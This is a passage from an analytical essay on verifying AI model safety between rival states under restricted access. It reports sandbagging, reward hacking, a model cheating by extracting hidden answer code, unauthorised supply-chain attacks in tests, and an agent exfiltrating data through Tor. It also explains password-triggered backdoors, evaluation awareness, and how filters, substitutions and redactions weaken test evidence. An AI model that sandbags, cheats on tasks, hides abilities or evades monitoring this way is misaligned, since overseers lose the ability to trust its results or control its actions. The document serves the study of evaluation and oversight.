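Engineers who certify critical software face the same difficulty when they require a long run without failures. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) shows how to allow for it. A cautious assessor should consider that the tests may tend to pass together even when the software falls short of its target. Slight doubts about independence make little difference to the assessor's final confidence.

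Adaptation can also make a test much stronger. Kaur considers a campaign in which the attacker makes a series of attempts and learns from each answer. It succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, so a failed campaign favours "safe" by a factor of 9. An ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. A high success rate against unsafe models isn't enough to make a good test, because a failed campaign would show nothing if campaigns succeeded just as often against safe models. Kaur chose these rates as illustrations and did not measure them.

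A host can therefore weaken the evidence more by interrupting a sequence of queries than by reducing their number. Suppose a campaign takes 200 queries, and each failed campaign favours "safe" by a factor of 9. With 840 queries, the testers can complete four campaigns, and if all four fail, the combined factor is 9 × 9 × 9 × 9, or 6,561. The true factor would be smaller, because the same team would probably try similar ideas each time. Now suppose the host allows 84,000 queries but clears the conversation after every five. If such short conversations succeed no more often against unsafe models than against safe ones, a null result favours neither conclusion. Testers might restore the model's memory by pasting the earlier exchange into a new message, unless the host also limits message length.

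A tester cannot find some failures any faster by learning from the model's earlier answers. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) considers a model that behaves dangerously only when the input contains a hidden trigger. The triggers are scattered among the possible inputs, and the model's other answers contain no clues to them, so each new query has the same small chance of hitting one. If one input in a million contains a trigger, a tester needs about three million queries for a 95% chance of finding one. That would take 125 days at 1,000 queries an hour and 34 years at 10 an hour.

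He also describes a trigger that works like a password. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a tester without the password could not distinguish a model with this trigger from a safe one through any feasible amount of testing. These are worst cases. In an ordinary attack, the tester can often use a partial answer to decide what to try next. However, a state that wanted to keep a dangerous ability for its own use would have good reason to build a model with a password.

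Seeing the model's internal activity would help testers, though perhaps less than they hope. By Srivastava's formula, about 62,000 samples are enough to guarantee an estimate of the risk to within five percentage points, with 95% confidence, using a detector that correctly classifies 90% of inputs with a trigger and 90% of those without. The samples would have to resemble the inputs the model receives in real use, and the host may want to keep those inputs secret too.

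### Forecasts from near misses

Testers may be able to learn more from a test with no failures by measuring how close the model came to failing. A language model can answer the same question differently each time. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the probability that a request produces the behavior being tested for its "elicitation probability". If a model complies with a dangerous request five times in 1,000, that request's elicitation probability is 0.5%. A tester who asked only once would probably record a refusal.

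Jones, of the AI company Anthropic, and his colleagues use these probabilities to predict how a model will respond to many more requests. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores from a small test. Extreme value theory, the statistics of extreme events such as record floods, suggests that the highest scores should rise in a nearly straight line as the logarithm of the number of requests increases. They fit a line to the ten scores and extend it to the larger number of requests.

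The researchers tested their method on requests for instructions on making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used 900 requests to predict the highest probability that any one of 90,000 requests would elicit the instructions, and 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, the method underestimated the true value 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

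A factor of ten is a large margin, but a clean run alone gives the testers only an upper bound. The forecasts assume that future requests will resemble those in the test, and the attackers in these experiments did not adapt. The researchers also extended their forecasts by at most a factor of 1,000, while a popular model may receive billions of requests.

Host restrictions would make the method hard to use. In their most realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 requests. Collecting those million or more answers at 1,000 queries an hour would take about six weeks. Testers with 840 queries could sample only eight requests 100 times each, which would give them eight scores when they need ten to fit the line. If they had to query the model through a filter, they would be forecasting how often failures get past the filter, not how often the model fails.

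In most of their experiments, the researchers instead read the probability that the model assigned to one particular dangerous answer, which takes a single query. But a model can give the same instructions in many other words. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) criticises this shortcut and proposes steering a copy of the model towards harmful answers, then correcting mathematically for the steering. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches the model's internal activity for rare failures. Both methods require more access than an endpoint that returns text provides.

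A host that wanted to keep its weights secret could still reveal the probabilities its model assigns to an agreed set of dangerous answers. The testers could then make at least a rough forecast from 840 queries, even if every visible answer was a refusal. But they would have to trust the reported probabilities, and a host willing to alter answers could also alter the probabilities.

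## Experiments that vary how much access testers get

The calculations so far rely on assumptions about how many failures a filter hides and how often a test exposes an unsafe model. Experiments with planted flaws can measure such quantities, because the researchers know the right answer and can count both detections and false alarms.

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues ran such an experiment as a game between four teams of people (*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*). They trained a model to exploit flaws in how its training scores answers instead of doing what users want, which is called reward hacking, and then to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

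Four teams are too few to give a reliable detection rate, and testers who have learned the answer can't take part again. Some later studies have therefore replaced the human testers with AI programs, which can repeat a search thousands of times.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A host that wants to hide a dangerous ability could train its model to do badly in tests, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) examined whether testers could detect it. Most of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. One team played a deceptive host and prepared five models. Two, called Cedar and Oak, underperformed on certain tasks unless the input contained a password. The other three did not sandbag, but the team gave two of them odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to make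 them look suspicious.

A team of three or four testers had to say which of five models were sandbagging. They first had 160 person-hours to question the models, read transcripts and examine internal activity, but they could not train the models. They classified only one model correctly. They identified Oak as sandbagging, but they also wrongly flagged all three honest models and judged Cedar, which was sandbagging, to be the only model fit for release. Tossing a coin for each model would have given 2.5 correct answers on average.

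The testers then got another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models. They trained a model on a single correct answer from a test and checked whether its score on the whole test improved. Cedar's scores rose sharply, so they now identified it as a sandbagger. They also cleared one of the honest models, but they withdrew their correct accusation against Oak and finished with two right out of five.

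Oak was sandbagging only on a set of cybersecurity exercises, and the testers ran out of time before they could train any model on those. When the researchers trained Oak on them after the game, its score rose by about 35 percentage points, which would probably have exposed the sandbagging. The rise also overstated the hidden ability, because the password improved Oak's score by only 13 points.

The black-box methods failed mainly because Cedar imitated a weaker model so closely that its mistakes looked genuine. The testers tried many instructions to see which models would suddenly improve, but some honest models improved as much as the sandbaggers. The testers also distrusted Yew, an honest small model padded to look larger. They expected better performance from a model of its apparent size, so they took its ordinary weaknesses as signs of deception. A rival state's testers may start out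 even more suspicious.

The white-box evidence was better, but the testers did not trust it. Their detector, which looked for signs of deception in a model's internal activity, gave consistently high readings for Cedar. But it also reacted to the double negatives in one of the honest models, and it did not help with Oak. Testers who cannot tell a real signal from a false one will find it even harder to persuade another government that a signal is real.

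Training was the most effective method, though it was better at removing sandbagging than at identifying it. Training on a single correct answer restored full performance in both sandbaggers, but it also raised one honest model's score on a science test by 10 points. This matters less if the testers only want to know what the model can do, because they can train it and measure the result without deciding whether the host cheated. But they would have to supply a correct answer to a dangerous question, probably on the host's computers, which would reveal what their state knows.

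The earlier conclusion that a failure found under restrictions is still strong evidence holds only if false alarms are rare. Here the testers accused every honest model in the first phase. Taylor and colleagues think the testers probably exaggerated their confidence, because the rules counted a sandbagger as caught only if the testers were at least 90% confident. Even so, an accusation of sandbagging seems much weaker evidence than a dangerous answer that anyone can reproduce.

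Unlike the hosts in the chemical trial inspections, the hosts in this game were trying to deceive, and their effort made a large difference. In a practice game with simpler models, the testers used black-box methods to catch one of two sandbaggers and accused no honest model. But the two games involved only ten models and one team of testers, too few to estimate detection rates. The rules also barred the hosts from training their models to fool detectors of internal activity. A real host would not be bound by that rule, so the white-box methods might do worse in practice.

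### Hidden behaviours and secrets

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues compared testing tools on a much larger scale. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and trained the models not to admit to them. The tester was an AI program that could always chat with the model and, in most set-ups, had one extra tool. It searched each model 16 times with each of 13 set-ups, making more than 11,000 searches in all. After each search it made ten guesses, and the researchers counted the search as a success if any guess was right.

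With chat alone, the tester succeeded in 35.5% of searches. The three best tools raised this to 51.6–58.0%. All three were black-box tools that used a second AI program to write many varied inputs. Tools for reading or changing the model's internal activity did worse than these, and some did worse than chat alone. One that pushed the model towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, partly because the model started reporting faults it did not have and the tester pursued them.

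At these rates, a null result is weak evidence that a model has nothing hidden. If a model with nothing hidden always passes, a null result after a search by chat alone favours "nothing hidden" by a factor of at most 1/(1 − 0.355), or about 1.6. With the best tool, the factor rises to 2.4. Both figures are on the high side because the tester had ten guesses. Every model in the study had something hidden, so the study does not show how often the tester would produce a false positive.

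The winning tools let the tester control parts of the conversation that a public chat service normally controls, such as the opening words of the model's reply. A host could remove that control without adding a filter or a rate limit. The second AI program also mattered, because when the tester had the same controls but had to write its own inputs, it succeeded in about 35% of searches, no better than with chat alone. A tight cap on queries would make it harder to try so many inputs.

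The results also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained each model. The best tool succeeded in 86.6% of searches on the easiest group of models, but on the hardest group no tool improved on chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Testers may not know how a host trained its model, and if they don't, they can't tell which of these results applies to their search.

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) obtained a similar result with simpler secrets. They trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. The secret was a particular word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender. A smaller AI model then tried to guess it. When the smaller model questioned the trained models directly, the best black-box methods let it guess correctly more than 90% of the time for the encoded instruction and the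 user's gender. White-box methods helped less, and almost no method worked well for the secret word.

The researchers suggest that the white-box results were weaker because these tools can detect only what the model is computing at that moment, and a model can refuse a direct question without drawing on its secret. White-box methods generally worked better when ordinary questions, such as requests for hints about the word, made the model use the secret. Testers with white-box access therefore still need well-chosen inputs and enough queries to find them.

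### What a filter hides

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has measured how its models respond to attacks with and without filters. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) used one filter to block dangerous requests before the model answered and another to stop dangerous answers as the model wrote them. They counted an attack as successful if the answer contained enough of the detail that a model without safeguards would have given. In the comparisons below, the model already had ordinary training to refuse harmful requests before any filters were added.

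| Attacks and filters | Success without these filters | Success with them | Share of failures hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated attacks, improved input and output filters | 86% | Under 5% | Over 94% |
| Human attacks, input filter only | 14% | 2% | 86% |
| Human attacks, input and output filters | 14% | 0.5% | 96% |

The last column is one minus the ratio of the success rate with the filters to the success rate without them. A realistic hidden share is therefore about 95%, somewhat below the 99% in the earlier examples, but still enough to greatly weaken a null result. If the filters hide 96% of failures, 840 clean queries rule out only failure rates above about 10% in the unfiltered model, compared with 0.36% without filters.

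Of every 14 successful human attacks, the input filter stopped 12 and the output filter stopped another 1.5. This causes a problem for the proposal that testers should read a random selection of blocked responses, because the model never writes a response when the input filter blocks the request. The host would have to run those requests again without the input filter and keep the responses for review.

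The hidden share also depends on who is attacking. The attackers in the study knew about the filters and often reworded dangerous questions to sound harmless. The researchers think this explains why only 14% of the attacks worked even without filters. Someone who stole the weights would not need to disguise the questions, so these figures may not describe what a thief could get from the model.

Testers who ask only ordinary questions might not notice the filters. They would have noticed the version that faced the human attackers, which refused about 44% of normal traffic, but the improved version increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. A later version refused one ordinary query in 2,000, as Cunningham, Wei and colleagues report in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026).

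Cunningham and colleagues compared old filters with new ones rather than filtered models with unfiltered ones, so their results don't provide another value for the hidden share. Attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in 695,000 queries to a system with the older type of filter (0.0187 per thousand queries) and one weakness in about 198,000 queries to the newest system (0.005 per thousand). Chance could explain this large drop. At the older rate, attackers would be expected to find about 3.7 weaknesses in the newest system, and they would find one or none about 12% of the time.

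Filters can also make a failure look less serious than it is. Cunningham and colleagues tried two ways of evading the older filters while the model answered difficult science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and 32.3% with the other. Testers who get a dangerous answer past a filter may therefore see a less accurate answer than the host's own staff could get without the filter.

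A null result also depends on the testers' skill. Participants in Anthropic's paid programme attacked an intermediate version of the filters with 569,000 queries, but none found a single method that got detailed answers to all the dangerous questions. Experts outside the programme found methods that worked on most such questions, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. A host can therefore weaken the evidence by restricting who may take part in a test, even if the endpoint stays the same.

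### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that someone is testing it. A model that recognises a test may behave more safely than it would in ordinary use, or hide what it can do. It may also behave worse if it concludes that its actions have no real consequences.

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. They collected 746 records of AI conversations and tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked each model which were which. Each model's score was how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older models.

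Those scores measure what a model can do when asked directly, not whether it considers the question on its own or acts on the answer. Li and colleagues cite other evidence that models sometimes raise the subject unprompted. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, saw Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason about being tested in up to a third of runs in some experiments. Anthropic reported that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being tested rose from 20% to 80% during its training.

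A model may recognise a test without showing it in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in six models, a simple detector reading internal activity could distinguish test prompts from real ones, with a score above 0.7 on the same scale. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which altering the internal activity associated with this recognition changed the models' safety-related behaviour. Testers need white-box access for both methods.

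Some indirect evidence suggests that models might be more likely to recognize a test if the setting is artificial. Li and colleagues found that every model they compared rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as less test-like than those written by other models. Writing style seemed to affect the ratings more than the users' requests did. If models respond to style, they might also notice when instructions are unusual or when the host cuts conversations off after a few messages.

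Before a test, the host and the testers could check whether the access restrictions change the model's behaviour by sending the same questions through an ordinary endpoint and a restricted one. If the model behaved more cautiously at the restricted endpoint, the testers would know that the restrictions were affecting the result. The comparison would miss a model that recognised the questions as a test at both endpoints, so the questions would have to resemble ordinary use.

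### The dispute over black-box access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case against relying on black-box tests. A model has too many possible inputs for testers to understand it from its answers alone, so they have to guess which inputs matter and may miss rare failures. Testers also cannot study a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer that knows the test questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

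White-box access makes up for some of this, and lets testers train the model to reveal dormant abilities. Casper and colleagues also recommend what they call outside-the-box access, which covers the developer's code, training data, documents and internal test results. In 2021, Google told the European Union that there would always be better ways to check an AI system than direct access to its source code, a claim Casper and colleagues call unsubstantiated.

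Another 2024 paper, *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argues that black-box access is the minimum for a useful audit. It says black-box tests provide evidence about the specific system being examined, work regardless of how the developer built it, and carry less risk than stronger access. It also claims that they are certain to show how the system would behave in practice. That claim is too strong for a test between rivals, because the host could supply a different model, and the real one could recognise that it was being tested.

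In the experiments with planted behaviours and secrets, the best black-box tools beat the white-box ones. This does not clearly count against Casper and colleagues, because those white-box tools read or altered the model's internal activity, and none of them trained the model. In the sandbagging game, where the testers could eventually train the models, training was the most effective method. White-box access therefore includes kinds of access that may differ greatly in value.

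The type of flaw also matters. A tester who tries enough varied inputs has a fair chance of catching a model that flatters people or favours one country, because the flaw will show in some of its answers, but a model that conceals an ability may never reveal it to a tester who lacks the password that unlocks it. A rival that mainly fears a hidden ability should probably ask for permission to train the model before asking to read the model's internal activity.

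Casper and colleagues describe an arrangement in which testers can run any procedure on a model, including training, but cannot copy it. A host might accept this more readily than handing over the weights, but it would still have reason to worry. Testers who can train a model can also remove its safeguards and learn what it is capable of, which would serve the purpose of the test but might also reveal a military secret.

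Extra access can make a test worse in practice, as happened when the AI testers followed false leads, although it should never make the best possible test worse, because testers can ignore a tool they do not need. A team with 84 hours might learn more from a generous rate limit and control over the whole conversation than from internal data it has never practised reading. In that case, it would make sense to negotiate first for the access the team already knows how to use.

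Casper and colleagues also want auditors to state what access they had and which methods they used, much as chemical inspectors report their access. The experiments suggest that an AI report should be more specific than "black-box" or "white-box" and state whether the testers could train the model, control the conversation format and see the model's word probabilities.

### The limits of planted flaws

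How researchers plant a flaw can change which kind of access looks best. In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues found that white-box methods worked very well on the model with a secret word. They later realised that the training material was so narrow that it left unusually clear traces in the model's internal activity. When they added ten times as much unrelated conversation to the training material, the white-box methods lost most of their advantage.

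Sheshadri and colleagues warn that their models may have the same weakness, because they too planted each behaviour through narrow additional training. A flaw that develops during a model's main training might be spread more widely through its weights and harder to find. But a model that has to reason about how to deceive its testers might write some of that reasoning down. The sandbagging models in Taylor and colleagues' game did not need such reasoning because they had learned the behaviour directly.

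The models were also a narrow sample. Both sandbaggers and the 56 models behind Sheshadri and colleagues' main results started from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model with 70 billion weights that Meta released in 2024. Cywiński and colleagues used the same model for one kind of secret and a model with 9 billion weights for the other two. These experiments don't show whether the tools would rank the same on the more capable models that governments are likely to worry about most.

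Better testers might change the ranking too. Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, as the tester, and it often failed to draw the right conclusion from useful evidence. In one case a white-box tool pointed to programming problems, which were relevant to the hidden behaviour, but the tester kept asking general questions about puzzles. A stronger AI program or an experienced person might have learned more from the same evidence.

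Planted flaws also make the search easier because the researchers decide in advance what counts as finding them. Cywiński and colleagues even told their tester what kind of secret to look for. A rival's testers may have to recognise a failure that neither they nor the host has imagined. Experiments with planted flaws can't measure how often testers would miss such a failure.

These studies varied the testers' tools, but none had testers search for a planted flaw through a host's filter or rate limit. Sheshadri and colleagues have released their models and their AI tester, so another team could repeat the searches with 840 queries and then 84,000, with and without a filter. That would replace some of the assumed detection rates with measured ones, at least for flaws of this kind.

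## What tests of deployed models reveal about host control

People who test commercial AI models already work under controls set by someone else. Their results show what hosts change, what they hand over and what testers have to take on trust. The results don't yield detection rates, because nobody plants a flaw for the testers to find.

### Endpoints that differ from the advertised model

Many companies rent out access to models that somebody else developed. If the developer has published the weights, anyone with enough computing power can run the real model and compare its answers with those from a rented endpoint. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, did this for four of Meta's Llama models, which nine companies offered through 31 endpoints in the summer of 2024.

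Because a model's answers vary, a single mismatch proves nothing, so the researchers compare batches of answers. For any two answers to the same prompt, they count the positions at which both have the same word or character. They then calculate a distance between the real model and the endpoint:

distance = (average matches between two real answers) + (average matches between two endpoint answers) − 2 × (average matches between one of each)

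Suppose two answers from the real model match at 12 positions on average, and so do two from the endpoint. If the endpoint runs the same model, an answer from the real model and one from the endpoint should also match at about 12 positions, which gives a distance of 12 + 12 − (2 × 12) = 0. If they match at only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. The researchers then check how often two batches from the real model would differ by that much by chance.

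In simulations, about 250 answers were enough to detect a compressed or secretly marked version of a model 77.4% of the time (the median across the changes tested). The method always detected a switch to an unrelated model. It also detected extra training on 1,000 examples more than half the time, even when the examples were computer code and the test prompts came from Wikipedia. A host that gave its model extra safety training before a visit might therefore leave traces in answers unrelated to safety.

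Eleven of the 31 commercial endpoints differed from Meta's weights. The test wrongly flags an endpoint that matches the original weights at most 1% of the time, so chance would explain less than one of those on average. One company's version of a Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from a different developer. The differences don't prove deception, since a company may compress a model to save money or set it up wrongly. But only two of the nine companies had disclosed any such change.

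A rival state's testers would not have a secret model's weights for comparison. They could still use the method to compare the private endpoint with the public service, or Monday's answers with Thursday's. At 10 queries an hour, however, 250 answers would take 25 of the 84 hours.

### Hosts that try to avoid detection

The companies in that study were probably not trying to fool testers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) simulated providers that were trying to. When a provider took a fifth of its answers from a compressed version of the model and the rest from the real one, Gao and colleagues' test flagged it no more often than it would flag an honest provider.

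Other checks were also unreliable. A provider can instruct a model to give a different name when asked what it is. Standard exams don't help much, since a compressed Llama model scored 77.84% on one where the original scored 78.17%. A provider can also recognise well-known exam questions and send only those to the real model. The probabilities that a model assigns to each word are better evidence, but testers need the real weights to check these probabilities, and the provider can refuse to reveal them. Cai and colleagues conclude that no software method works reliably against a provider determined to cheat, and they favour hardware that proves which model is running.

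*API-TAIL* (TokenRhythm Technologies, 2026) has since narrowed this gap. It scores each answer by how surprising it would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which tend to make a whole batch of answers more or less surprising, so the method first adjusts for the batch and then counts the answers that still look odd. When a provider replaced 10% of its answers, the method caught it with 200 queries at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 set-ups. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time.

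The three exceptions all involved the previous release of the same model. In one of them, the method almost never detected the substitution, even with 400 queries. A host that wanted to show testers a safer model would probably choose a close relative of the real one, which is the hardest substitute to detect. *API-TAIL* also requires the advertised model's weights, so a rival could use it on a published model but not on a secret one.

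These studies also assume that the cheat wants to save money and so has to replace many answers. A state hiding a dangerous ability has to replace only the answers that would reveal it. It could let the real model handle every ordinary question and pass any identity check that used those questions. Testers could run the check on their dangerous questions instead, but they might get only short refusals, which reveal little about which model wrote them.

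### Proxies and a leaderboard

The owner of a public product can't prepare for testers it doesn't know about, but testers in a country where the product is not on sale may have to go through a middleman. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied 17 unofficial services that resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini. It found that 187 research papers had used these services, many by authors in places such as China, where the official versions are restricted.

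The researchers examined 24 endpoints from three of the most popular services. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares a model's answers with those of known models on carefully chosen questions. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service and about 37% through all three resellers. Some endpoints gave less harmful answers than the official model, and others scored nearly twice as high for harmfulness.

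A Chinese team that tested an American model this way could therefore report a failure the real model doesn't have, or miss one it does have. Zhang and colleagues say that a fingerprint match supports a claim about which model is running but doesn't prove it. They did not contact the resellers during the study, because a warning might have changed how the endpoints behaved. Official testers in an agreed inspection would not have that option.

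A developer can also submit a special version of its own model for testing. In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its high ranking on LMArena, a public leaderboard on which users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The ranked model was an experimental version that Meta had adapted for conversation, not the one that people could download. LMArena complained that Meta should have made this clearer. The released version ranked much lower when LMArena later tested it.

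Meta replied that it experiments with many custom variants of its models, and it denied a separate accusation that it had trained Llama 4 on test questions. Its announcement had described the leaderboard version as experimental, so it had partly disclosed the difference. But more votes on the experimental version could never have shown how the released one would perform, just as more queries to a curated endpoint cannot remove doubt about the model behind it. People could compare the two versions only because Meta had published the other one.

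### What OpenAI gave METR, and what it asked METR to believe

Evaluators who work with a developer can see more than its customers can. METR, a research organisation in California, measures how well AI models carry out long tasks without help. It has tested several of OpenAI's models before or around their release.

In August 2025, METR could read GPT-5's written reasoning, which a host following the chemical treaty's example might have hidden. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI program that reviewed this reasoning helped establish that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also caught the model cheating on many tasks. OpenAI also answered a list of questions about the model, which METR called an assurance checklist.

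METR left some of this out of its published evaluation. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the omissions were details of the checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and background on an interim report METR had sent to OpenAI. He said none of them affected the conclusions. Readers have to trust him on that, as METR had to trust OpenAI on parts of the checklist.

METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November and published a summary of what OpenAI had told it. OpenAI said it had neither artificially suppressed the abilities METR was measuring nor directly trained the model to hide bad intentions in its reasoning. It also said it had shared any technique known to drastically improve the model's performance. METR did not verify these statements and assumed for its assessment that they were true.

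METR did have some evidence of its own. The model succeeded roughly half the time on tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours 40 minutes, in line with the trend from earlier models, and its reasoning contained no sign of deliberate underperformance. But METR admitted that this evidence was weak. A model trained to imitate a slightly weaker one, as Cedar was in the sandbagging game, would also produce an unsurprising score, so the test might not have revealed it if OpenAI's first assurance had been false.

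OpenAI gave METR more access and information for GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. METR (2026) lists endpoint access to the final model, a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards) and the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI also supplied a guide to its software for running the model and new answers to a questionnaire, and told METR about incidents inside the company. The list does not include the weights or permission to train the model.

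Testers who can send the same attacks to a model with and without its safeguards can measure, rather than guess, how many failures the safeguards hide. A rival host might allow this for a few hundred queries even if it refused to provide the unprotected model for the whole test.

The extra access still did not give METR a reliable measurement, because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the length of task that Sol could complete half the time depended on how it counted such runs:

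| Treatment of cheating | Estimated task length |
|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours (95% interval: 5 to 40) |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours (95% interval: 13 to 11,400) |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust, so its own test did not settle whether Sol was far ahead of other leading models. It concluded that Sol was not, relying on the long-term trend and on other test scores supplied by OpenAI, the host. This is reasonable when assessing a company you broadly trust, but a rival government would probably treat the same scores as the host's assessment of itself.

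METR was reassured that OpenAI had noticed and reported Sol's bad behaviour, including the model's attempts to hide it. But METR said it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved less, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. METR thought testing before release could not rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### Redactions that a reviewer can read

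Anthropic has tried a different arrangement, in which METR reviews the company's own case that its models are safe. The first review covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own initiative. Anthropic gave METR both redacted and unredacted versions of the company's report for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

When METR reviewed Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, it could read five passages that the public version lacks. It also received a draft of an internal Anthropic review and answers to more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). METR judged Anthropic's redactions against four criteria, including their scope, and tried to point out where its conclusions depended on evidence that the public could not see.

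This is a good use of managed access. The host keeps its secret from the public, but someone outside the company reads the redacted passage and reports whether the redaction was reasonable. A chemical weapons inspector who looks behind a shroud does much the same for the governments that later read the inspection report. Two rival states might copy this arrangement if they could agree on a reader they both trusted, but that is harder than finding one Anthropic trusts.

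METR agreed with Anthropic's assessment of the sabotage risk. But a reviewer who starts from the developer's argument is more likely to find faults in it than to find a danger the developer never considered. Red-teaming is supposed to find such dangers. METR's access to unredacted text was therefore no substitute for attacking the model, although it could help testers decide what to attack.

The text of the report changed during METR's review, which covered versions dated 11 February and 3 March. METR (2026) promised a further review if the final public version contained changes that materially affected METR's opinions. METR made a similar promise in METR (2026), its review of another Anthropic report, on the risk of AI automating AI research. An agreement on testing models could include the same safeguard, so that a null result for one version of a model would not automatically cover the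 next.

### Testing with the filters off

As a trusted partner, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) can switch off developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous hacking activity. Most testers lack this access. AISI uses it to find out what a model can do without the filters, and acknowledges that the public doesn't get the models in this form.

In September 2026 AISI published a test of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with those classifiers off. The test looked for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people will install. AISI found that Astra carried out such attacks without authorisation more often than earlier OpenAI models. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated, and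 nobody had asked the model to attack those targets.

If OpenAI had left its classifiers on and they had hidden 95% of these attacks, AISI would have seen a completed attack in only about 1.5% of runs. A test of 100 runs would have had a 23% chance of showing none. The 95% figure is roughly the share of automated attacks that Anthropic's filters stopped in the experiment by Sharma and colleagues, and OpenAI's classifiers may hide more or less than that.

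The choice of test also mattered. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, by the security company Socket, describes another simulation, in which reviewers flagged 34 fairly serious actions by Astra in 54,218 tasks, against 73 by Sol. Someone who saw only that comparison would have thought Astra the safer model, so a host that can choose the setting of a test may not need to filter anything.

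Full access also has risks for the tester. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving one of its test systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The AI agent responsible was being evaluated with access to the open internet and no cyber classifiers to stop it. AISI has since changed its security and says there is more to do.

A host could fairly cite that incident if a rival asked for an unfiltered model. If the model escaped control during the test, it might attack computers in either country, and each side would suspect the other of planning it. Testing inside a sealed system would reduce the danger, but the model might behave differently because the setting looked artificial.

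### Assurances compared with the chemical rules

OpenAI's assurances to METR resemble the alternative means in the chemical weapons treaty, but OpenAI gave them voluntarily. No treaty required it to offer something else if METR found an answer unconvincing.

The kind of evidence differs too. Inspectors can analyse a sample from a drain without trusting the host, but no physical sample could confirm OpenAI's statement that it had not suppressed a model's abilities. METR could test part of that statement by comparing it with the model's reasoning and by trying different ways to improve the model's performance. But nobody outside the company could confirm how OpenAI had trained the model without seeing its training records or questioning its staff.

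METR comes closer to the treaty in recording the access it received. In its report on Sol, METR lists what OpenAI supplied and discloses that it worked under a confidentiality agreement and that OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text before publication. Both sides understood informally that OpenAI would check only for confidential information, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone because of the review.

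OpenAI had the legal right to block METR's conclusions about risk if they relied on non-public information. METR therefore warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. A chemical host can ask the OPCW to remove unrelated secrets from a report, but it cannot veto the findings. Between rivals, a veto would make a null result worthless as evidence, since the host could have allowed publication only because the testers found nothing.

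METR accepts no payment for these evaluations, according to *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But companies do give it free access and computing credits, which they can withdraw. An evaluator that wants to keep its access has some reason to soften its criticism, although METR's published criticism of Sol suggests that it does not avoid awkward findings.

These hosts were mostly willing, and their testers were not enemies. OpenAI, Anthropic and METR are all American, so a court could enforce their confidentiality agreements. AISI belongs to the government of a close ally. Even so, METR had to assume that some of the developer's statements were true, and it needed the developer's consent to publish. A rival would probably receive less access and believe fewer of the host's assurances, and both would weaken its null results.

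### Evaluators inside the companies

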